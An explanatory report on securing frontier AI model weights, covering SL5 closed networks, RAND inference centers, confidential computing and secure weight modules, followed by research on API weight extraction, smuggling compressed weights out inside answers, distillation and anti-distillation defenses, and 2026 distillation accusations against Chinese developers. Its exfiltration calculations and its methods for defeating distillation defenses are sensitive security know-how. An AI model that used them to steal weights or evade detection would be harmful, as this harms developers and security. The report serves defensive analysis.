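Engineers have proposed several ways to protect a model's weights while the model is running. The strictest design serves only people inside a guarded network. The design that could serve the whole public relies on chips whose security a foreign intelligence agency might break if it had physical access to them.

### A closed network for a company's own researchers

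The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group of security specialists from AI companies, data center operators and government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out the group's first draft standard, version 0.1. The standard is meant to protect against operations on the scale of 1,000 expert attackers working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

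The model runs on a network with no connection to any outside network, including the internet. The network can link several buildings through encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw. Every machine and desk with access must be inside a "Red Zone", which is much like a SCIF, with double-door entrances, shielding against radio signals and no wireless devices. Only people who have passed the highest of five levels of company vetting may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

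The weights stay in enclaves within this network. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network line may directly connect two enclaves. To move a full copy of the weights between enclaves, staff would have to carry it on an encrypted disk.

Every program in an enclave must be tested and carry a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. The AI chips check the signature before running the code. Staff cannot write and try out code inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that attackers could combine approved operations into a harmful sequence, for example by using one to copy some weights and another to send out the copy. Current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy would be chips that accept operations only in an approved order.

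When a researcher in a Red Zone sends a question to the enclave, the model answers it there. Software can remove the model's hidden reasoning to save space before the answer leaves through hardware that enforces the outbound limit.

The draft does not yet say how low the limit should be. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of a very strict limit. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years. But that rate could serve only about 6,750 people, each receiving 2,000 tokens of text a day.

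The limit is meant for cases where the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the draft calls for other controls otherwise. A mass-market service would not meet this condition. The service in the earlier example sends out four times the size of its weights every day.

A model secured under the SL5 draft as written could not serve the public, because the draft specifies a network with "no publicly accessible system components". A company that added an internet gateway would no longer meet the standard. The number of users inside the network depends on how many people the company can vet or escort and how many guarded desks it can build. That number is probably in the hundreds, or a few thousand at a very large company.

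A gateway would also conflict with other parts of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues say a model's outputs need protection because a rival could use them for distillation, but a public service gives its outputs to anyone with an account. They also treat all incoming data as a possible attack. Software must screen it in a separate area, and people must review all or a sample of what the software flags. If 500 million users each asked one question a day and the software flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 50,000 questions a day to review or sample from.

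These restrictions make more sense for the draft's main use case, a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at this stage, more of the value of a company's best model comes from internal research and less from sales to customers. AI agents could run their experiments on the wider closed network, while the model that directs them stays in the enclave.

Even for this purpose, the draft does not settle whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. It suggests that companies might need classified contracts or new legal powers. A company that signed a classified contract to improve its vetting would also move closer to giving the government a legal basis for classifying its weights.

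### RAND's data centers for finished models

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that proven technologies are now enough to build an SL5 facility, provided that it only runs a trained model. A center that does no training or research needs fewer programs and fewer people with access.

The design first divides the center into strictly separate parts, so that a hacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. For instance, the part that receives questions does not need to be able to read the model's weights.

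Data passes between parts through data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. If questions enter through one diode and answers leave through another, a hacker who sends in a malicious question cannot pull data back along the same line. Any stolen data has to leave with the answers, so defenders can concentrate their checks there. But a diode does not limit how much data flows in its permitted direction, so the outgoing link still needs a cap or a filter.

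RAND also calls for formal verification of the rules that govern exchanges between the parts. Engineers write down exactly what a component should do, then prove mathematically that its design does this for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Proofs are practical only for fairly simple components, which is one reason RAND keeps features to a minimum, down to the circuits. Proofs also cover only what the engineers wrote down, so a proof about a data link doesn't protect against a bribed employee.

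The resulting center has limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter. An emergency agency might accept these limits in return for a system that an enemy cannot easily steal or tamper with. A commercial developer would find them much harder to accept because it constantly adds features and corrects faults. RAND therefore recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so its confidence is based on the record of the individual technologies rather than on a working center.

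Unlike the SL5 network, such a center could answer some outside users. With the one-year limit from the earlier example, it could serve about 340,000 people, or several million with good compression. That might be enough for a country's emergency services, but not for a popular chatbot.

### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Confidential computing uses the chips in an ordinary data center to hide the model from the center's staff. Standard encryption protects the weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before computing with them, because methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the chip and its memory, which even the server's operating system cannot read.

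Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could serve a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company, since renamed Irregular. A question and its answer would go through these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them with a cloud provider. A separate key service holds the key that can decrypt them.
2. A server starts a small program, the loader, inside the protected area. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader's code and signs it. This signed record, called an attestation, proves which code is running.
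3. The loader sends the attestation to the key service. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint belongs to an approved loader, the key service sends the key in an encrypted form that only this loader can read.
4. The loader decrypts the weights. On some servers, the main processor encrypts them again for the short trip to the AI chip. As Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains, the AI chip decrypts them in a region of its own memory that hardware firewalls close off from cloud administrators.
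5. The user's device checks an attestation too, then encrypts the question so that only the loader can read it. The cloud provider passes the question along without seeing what it says.
6. The model computes the answer inside the protected area. The loader encrypts the answer and sends it to the user's device, which decrypts it.

The server completes the first four steps when it starts up and doesn't need to reload the weights for each question. In a simpler version, the cloud provider decrypts the question before it reaches the protected area. This still protects the weights, but the provider can read the conversation.

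The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can let outsiders inspect its code. The government could therefore keep a model's weights secret while letting customers check the software that handles their questions.

Confidential computing does not limit the number of users. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Meta and Google among the companies that already use it, or have announced that they will, for consumer AI features. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots. But the consumer services use it mainly to keep people's messages private from the companies themselves, so they are good evidence that it can work at a large scale but much weaker evidence that it can protect a model's weights from a spy agency.

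The method could also reduce the number of people who need security clearances. If officials trusted the chips to keep the weights unreadable to technicians who replace parts in a rented data center, they might not have to clear all of those technicians.

### Which thieves confidential computing stops

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the protected area, including the operating system, storage and network. A hacker who breaks into the cloud provider, or a dishonest administrator there, should therefore find only encrypted weights. This protects against some of the most likely ways to steal a model from rented servers. A thief could still keep the encrypted file and hope to steal the key later or break the encryption with a future computer.

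A key service run by the cloud provider is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could change the service's rules and make it decrypt the weights. For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND's 2024 framework requires the key to stay inside the protected area, a design that is harder to build. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old loaders. Otherwise an attacker could start one with a known flaw, pass the attestation check and use the flaw to reach the weights.

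Confidential computing is weakest against attackers with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that such attackers can defeat the protections of some current chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection.

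A company worried about criminals on the internet may accept this weakness, but a government that wants to keep weights from a foreign state probably can't, because that state could recruit a technician. The obvious remedy is to put the chips in guarded buildings, where guards keep people away from the hardware and encryption protects against hackers. The company would have to give up many of its rented and foreign sites. The guarded sites could still serve hundreds of millions of people, but only without a strict limit on outbound data, so the service would not meet the SL5 draft.

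### A federal draft that assumes public access

In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the government's security guidance, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) for comment. The draft considers a data center that serves outside customers and divides it into zones for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone contains an AI gateway that receives outside requests and sends each one to a suitable server. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that accepting outside requests exposes this zone to greater risks than its equivalent in a scientific supercomputer.

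The draft recommends that operators continually check the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, and use confidential computing to protect data while chips process it. People should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. Some high-security centers could also limit how fast data passes through their gateways. The draft doesn't specify a rate and makes the limit optional, whereas the SL5 draft relies on it as the final barrier.

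Guo and Tomlinson also want operators to log users' questions and the model's answers, partly to detect distillation. Such logging is hard to combine with the most private form of confidential computing, which prevents the operator from reading either. A developer could run the monitoring software inside the protected area and let only its warnings out. But that would add code next to the weights, and customers would have to accept software that inspects their conversations.

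The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. A separate effort will deal with buildings, power and cooling equipment, suppliers and staff. NIST's guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. If the government classified a model, the company could not assume that following NIST's advice was enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared older, widely used security standards with the needs of centers that train frontier models, and found that the standards were not written for such centers. For example, they do not sufficiently cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training to recover from faults. A stolen checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The paper also found that companies must either treat these sites like traditional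 data centers or improvise their own controls.

### What companies do now

Leading companies are interested in these designs, but their public commitments fall well short of SL5. According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3. Others have made no public commitment.

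The report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though attackers had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled intelligence service would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

Companies have said more about their plans for confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the systems that serve customers. Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. For instance, companies have trouble managing keys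 at scale and investigating security incidents when they can't look inside the protected area.

Encryption in the data center does not protect a copy of the weights on a laptop. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though Thiergart expected this to become less common. Security managers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not commit either company to adopting it.

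Bengio and colleagues estimate that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Thiergart and colleagues say that improving chip security is also slow, because companies that want new security features must persuade chipmakers to include them while the basic design is still open.

### Whether better hardware could change the answer

Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody could yet be confident that an internet-connected model's weights were safe from theft. RAND's August 2026 design does not overturn that warning, because its data centers gain security partly by limiting connections. A public chatbot needs a permanent route from the internet to the model, even if that route passes through many gateways.

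Gekker and colleagues, including Nevo as a senior author, argue for a new kind of hardware called a secure weight module. It would resemble the tamper-resistant devices that banks use to protect cryptographic keys. The module would store the weights and do all the model's computing inside a sealed unit. Outsiders could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading or copying the weights.

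Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A module designed to serve a protected model would have no operating system and would perform only the operations needed to run the model. It would hold the weights in one section of memory and the questions and answers in another, with fixed pathways that kept the weights from moving between them. Because the module would be much simpler than a general-purpose AI chip, engineers would have a better chance of proving that it worked as intended. It could also erase its contents if someone tried to open it.

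Gekker and colleagues suggest the module should slow a model by less than 10%. If engineers met that target and manufacturers could produce enough modules, a company could serve nearly as many people as it does now. Uncleared technicians might be able to handle the sealed units, which would remove one of the main obstacles to running a classified model at many sites.

The module does not exist yet. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance strong enough to stop a state would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete device to be several years away. The device would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip, which is far more complicated than the circuits in a bank's key device.

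The module would also need a safe way to release answers, which researchers have not yet developed. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detail with each answer, adding small random changes, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Even if these measures protected the weights completely, they might not prevent distillation.

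## Experiments on what a model's answers give away

A company that guards its model's weights perfectly still has to send answers to users. Researchers have tested whether those answers reveal parts of the weights and how well another model can learn from the answers. They have also estimated how quickly a thief who had already broken into the servers could smuggle out all the weights by hiding them in the answers.

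### Recovering one layer through a public interface

To choose each token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Until 2024, some companies let customers who connected their own software to a model see the probabilities of the top few tokens. These customers could also raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop the model from using a certain word.

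In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used these two features to recover the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The queries cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. OpenAI had given permission, and the researchers deleted the data afterward.

The final layer was exposed because of its shape. A model condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. The final layer is a table of weights, *W*, that converts this list, *h*, into one score for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary:

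scores = *W* × *h*

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the width is only a few thousand, so the lists of scores can differ in only *d* independent ways, no matter how varied the prompts are. Counting those ways gives the width. The same data also gives the table *W*, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

OpenAI confirmed the widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues also found the widths of two versions of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish those widths. They estimated that extracting the full final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it.

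In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but suspected that faulty outputs had inflated it, and chose 4,096 because designers usually make the width a power of two. From that width they guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights at a time, though the whole model could have been much larger.

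The final layer is a small part of a large model. If the trillion-weight model in the earlier example had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 16,000, its final layer would hold 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, whose calculations are not a simple multiplication. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

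### What providers changed after 2024

OpenAI and Google altered their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). This took a useful tool from developers, who had used the scores to control a model's output. A company could instead change the model's architecture so that the scores no longer reveal its width, but Finlayson and colleagues point out that this requires training a new model. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly to disguise the width.

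Researchers do not appear to have extracted much more from commercial models since then. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey from November, still uses the 2024 results as its main example of recovering exact weights. An intelligence agency with a better method would keep it secret, so the published research shows only the minimum that can be extracted.

A public interface can also reveal which model is running behind it. The survey describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. It uses only the text of the answers, so hiding the probabilities does not stop it. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the probabilities also act as a signature, which changes when a company retrains its model. If a government quietly moved a classified model behind a public service, foreign customers might notice that something had changed.

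Revealing probabilities for only the top few tokens still exposes some information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details that a query had not asked about. Those details come from the model's input, so this matters to a customer with confidential documents but does not expose the weights.

### Hiding the whole file among the answers

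The study of weight compression by Brown and colleagues assumes that an attacker has broken in, controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot physically remove a disk. The company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to fake accounts.

Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days needed with a simple formula:

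days = compressed file size ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can be hidden)

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights that takes up 3.6 TB, and 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users. The attacker can hide stolen data in a tenth of what each account receives, and the company has a 0.1% chance of catching the attack each day. In the main scenario, the attacker compresses the model to 1/32 of its size. The table applies the formula to three kinds of service.

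| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Time with compression | Chance of finishing undetected, without and with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months | 0.2%, 83% |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days | 89%, 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours | 99.4%, nearly 100% |

The kind of output matters as much as the compression. Adding one picture a day makes the theft about fifty times faster. A company could therefore protect a classified model much better by having it produce only text and leaving pictures and speech to separate models on other servers.

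The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Brown and colleagues call it highly situational, yet their formula uses the same rate regardless of how much data the attacker takes. With a 5% daily chance of detection, the six-month theft would almost certainly fail, while the four-day theft would still succeed about 83% of the time.

### How far the weights can shrink

Companies already compress their models, but the compressed models have to run quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged file and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues report that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss.

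Their best evidence comes from a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. They compressed its weights from 16 bits each to 1.15, then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the compression in the main scenario, it fell to 48.4%. Random guessing would score about 25%.

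A larger model, Qwen2-7B, dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though it had much less repair training. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the researchers measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the restored model could still answer questions. The match was good even at 0.1 bits, which suggests that big models may compress very well.

The earlier example already stores each weight in 8 bits, so compression would shrink it less. At 1.15 bits per weight, its 1 TB file would shrink to about 144 gigabytes. If an outbound limit were set so that the full file took a year to send, the compressed file would take less than eight weeks.

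Brown and colleagues tested three defenses:

- **Training the model to resist compression.** This raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.
- **Regularly rearranging the weights.** This is the same idea that Redwood Research suggested. The researchers found a fairly cheap way to put the pieces of a single layer back into a consistent order. Rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder, so the defense may still slow a thief down.
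- **Marking the weights.** A hidden code recorded where and when the company had made each copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

Brown and colleagues prefer the marking because it is reliable and takes few resources. But it only helps investigators trace a copy after the theft, which is of little use if a foreign government is running the model in its own secret data center.

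In *CloakLM*, Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the weights in the chips' memory to defend against a different thief, one who reads the memory or the cables from outside the serving software. They report almost no loss of speed, but say that an attacker who has taken over the server's operating system can defeat the method. Brown and colleagues have a similar attacker in mind.

### How much a student model learns

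Distillation requires no break-in, and laboratory results vary widely with what the teacher model reveals to its student.

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 4 billion weights averaged 15.6% on difficult mathematics competitions, while its teacher averaged 56.5%. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's written solutions raised the student's average only to 17.3%. When the student also learned from the teacher's token probabilities, it reached 33% to 35%. The restrictions that providers introduced to protect the final layer therefore also make distillation harder.

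A student model can learn more from a teacher model's text by working with the teacher than by copying from a fixed collection. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let a student consult a stronger model during long tasks and then learn from the advice. Working alone afterward, the student scored 59.8, compared with 55.4 when it imitated the advised answers and 52.1 when it learned only from its own successes. On software tasks outside its training, this student of 9 billion weights scored 30.3%, almost level with the 30.6% of a 35-billion-weight model of the same generation. This is worrying for a company that sells AI agents, because ordinary customers also ask for advice throughout long tasks.

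A secret model's greater ability would not normally make it a worse teacher. Some researchers have suspected that a small student model cannot learn well from a teacher that is much more capable. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers with 9 billion and 27 billion weights on five reasoning tasks. Both improved their students, and on four of the tasks, students of every size did at least as well with the larger teacher. These teachers are small by current standards, so the result may not extend to the largest models.

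### Whether hiding the reasoning helps

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning makes good training material because it shows how to break a problem into steps. Companies now commonly hide it and give users a short summary of it with the answer.

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested whether an attacker could compensate for the missing reasoning text. They trained a helper model to write plausible reasoning that fitted a given answer and summary, then trained a student model on the invented reasoning.

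The clearest test used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, because its reasoning is public and the researchers could compare the invented version with the real one. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics questions, before any extra training. It scored 43.7% after training on R1's real reasoning and 36.3%, about half the improvement, after training on reasoning invented by a helper that had learned from a much weaker model. The score was only 29.7% when the attacker had the final answers without the summaries. Withholding the summaries as well would have removed most of the benefit in this test.

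Zhang and colleagues then tried OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. Asking it 10,000 questions cost $173. With a helper trained on R1's reasoning, the student's JEEBench score rose to 43.7% after 10,000 questions and 44.5% after 15,000, still far below GPT-5.4 mini's 85.1%. The student did not improve on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

Most of that gain may not have come from GPT-5.4 mini. The student also reached 43.7% when it trained directly on R1's reasoning, which anyone could obtain. With the weaker helper, the OpenAI model's answers raised the student's score only from 28.3% to 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to matter more when the teacher is well ahead of every model the attacker can freely use. That would presumably be true of a classified model, but R1 was about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, so the experiment did not test this case.

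Later work tries to improve the invented reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) warns that a helper trained on a single model may not suit a teacher that reasons differently, and tries to correct this. *TraceForge* (2026) writes reasoning in the student's style, because a student may learn more from that than from the teacher's original words. The paper also cites researchers who recovered hidden reasoning that a provider had sent in encrypted form.

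### Making the answers harder to learn from

Providers can also alter the text they release. In *DistillGuard* (2026), Jiang tested nine versions of such defenses on a student model trained on 10,000 replies. Paraphrasing the replies had almost no effect. Replacing 30% of them with wrong answers made the student slightly worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or programming. Removing the reasoning was the only defense that had a large effect, and it did so only in mathematics.

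Jiang's student model may not have learned much from distillation, even without a defense. It scored 67.8% on a standard mathematics test afterward, while the same model scored 71.2% before any extra training in Zhang and colleagues' study, though the two teams may have marked answers differently. Jiang's results are therefore better evidence of how much the defenses harm honest users than of how much they protect.

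A more sophisticated defense, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher toward words that should harm a student's training while keeping its answers mostly correct. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested it on school mathematics problems. Accuracy dropped from 57% to 34% for a student that treated all the replies equally, but a student that gave more weight to the most useful replies still reached 52%. The researchers also designed a defense that needs less computation, Product-of-Experts, which favors words to which a weak model also assigns high probability.

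The table compares the drawbacks. "Honest users" means the accuracy of the answers ordinary customers would receive. Jiang used harder problems than Allouah and colleagues, so the scores are comparable only within each study.

| Defense | Study | Student's score | Honest users' score | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy paraphrasing | Jiang | 68% → 69% | 78% → 72% | not measured |
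| 30% wrong answers | Jiang | 68% → 67% | 78% → 60% | not measured |
| Cutting replies at 512 tokens | Jiang | 68% → 64% | 78% → 68% | not measured |
| Removing the reasoning | Jiang | 68% → 31% | 78% → 13% | not measured |
| Antidistillation sampling | Allouah and colleagues | 57% → 52% | 87% → 82% | 2.9 times as long |
| Product-of-Experts | Allouah and colleagues | 57% → 49% | 87% → 82% | 1.6 times as long |

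Hiding reasoning would probably do less harm in a commercial service than the drop to 13% suggests, because the service can let its model finish thinking and then show only the answer. Users would still be unable to check the steps.

Slower answers would also mean more copies of the model to guard. The earlier example needed about 1,160 servers at full load, and antidistillation sampling would raise that to about 3,400 if the ratio stayed the same. The increase would probably be smaller for a very large model, because the extra calculations use a small model and would add proportionally less work.

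Libon and colleagues found several other weaknesses in antidistillation sampling. Its original tests assumed that an attacker would ask each question once and use the replies unedited. Simple clean-up of the replies restored much of the learning that the defense had prevented, and asking twice as many questions removed nearly all the protection at the weaker settings. A provider could limit repeated questions, but honest users also need to repeat questions because the defense gives them more wrong answers.

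The defense also failed almost completely when the attacker could supply the first word of each reply. Some services let users do this, though Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Other researchers have focused on the harm to readers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling can fill the reasoning with meaningless fragments or mixed languages even when the final answer is right, and proposes a version that produces more readable text. The method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the model has finished it. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can also make the text much less useful to readers.

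A provider could alter replies only for suspected copiers, leaving most customers unaffected. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the model's writing when a detector flags a suspected copier. The experiments measured the defense's effects only after it was turned on, so its value in practice depends on the detector. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that detection is difficult because each question in an attack may look ordinary, and the pattern appears only across many requests.

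### What a government could still keep secret

On this evidence, a government could keep nearly all of a model's weights secret from people who only use the service. Token probabilities are the main output that could reveal weights, since researchers have calculated real weights from them. A classification guide might therefore have to forbid releasing these numerical scores, even if it left the model's ordinary answers unclassified.

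None of the experiments recovered a whole commercial model from its answers alone. To steal the entire model file, an attacker would still have to break in, and could then use the public service to hide the data. Spending money on keeping attackers out of the servers and detecting them quickly would protect the file better than changing the wording of answers.

The model's abilities are less well protected. Student models in these studies usually stayed well behind their teachers, but no defense stopped them from learning without also making the service worse for honest users. The experiments mostly used small models and mathematics problems with known answers, so they give little idea of how much of a leading model's skill at, say, finding software flaws a well-funded rival could copy from millions of the model's replies.

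## Copying through public access, and how long a lead lasts

Rivals have copied from commercial models on a much larger scale than in any laboratory experiment. In 2026, American companies and government agencies accused most of China's best-known AI developers of training on answers from Claude, GPT and other American models. The American companies can count the questions sent to their models, but they can't directly see how much the answers improved a rival's model.

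### The February accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

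MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at about 150,000 exchanges, but that was still about 15 times the size of the 10,000-question experiment on GPT-5.4 mini. Its questions were also well chosen for training. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a marking scheme, and produce inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.

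Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one request, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It then linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular DeepSeek researchers.

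Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that releases a stronger model to the public may have almost no time before others start copying it.

According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google also disclosed attacks by Chinese firms. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's account as the most detailed of the three.

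### Larger campaigns and the government's response

The copying continued after the February disclosure. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a new campaign, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and given counts for five of them, over periods of different lengths.

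| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Sent its own customers' questions to Claude and kept some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Did the same with some customers who used coding tools |
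| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaned up captured reasoning for training and sought hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that would be about 6 billion tokens a day, or 0.6% of the output of the example service with 500 million users. A provider could easily miss this in its total traffic.

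The other two developers obtained conversations in ways that are harder to block. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' software. A buyer of transcripts doesn't need an account, so the provider can't stop the purchase by banning one. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also singles out bought conversations as difficult to stop. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic concluded that the service was meant to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

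In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed to Anthropic almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One user, whom Anthropic judged to be probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek passed on working credentials for a Russian government database. Public access can also expose a rival state's secrets to the provider, and a government that took a model off the market would lose this source of information.

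The US government's first response was an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities of running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns (WYSU, 2026). The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). They judged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean it directed them.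 At the end of the month OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot as well (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### What the accused companies and sceptics say

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory from The Next Web or other outlets. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

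The fullest rebuttal came from Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, in an interview for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and argued that the whole industry uses distillation. The technique is common, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the company uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. But its complaint is that these developers used false accounts and broke its terms of service, which Tian's argument doesn't address.

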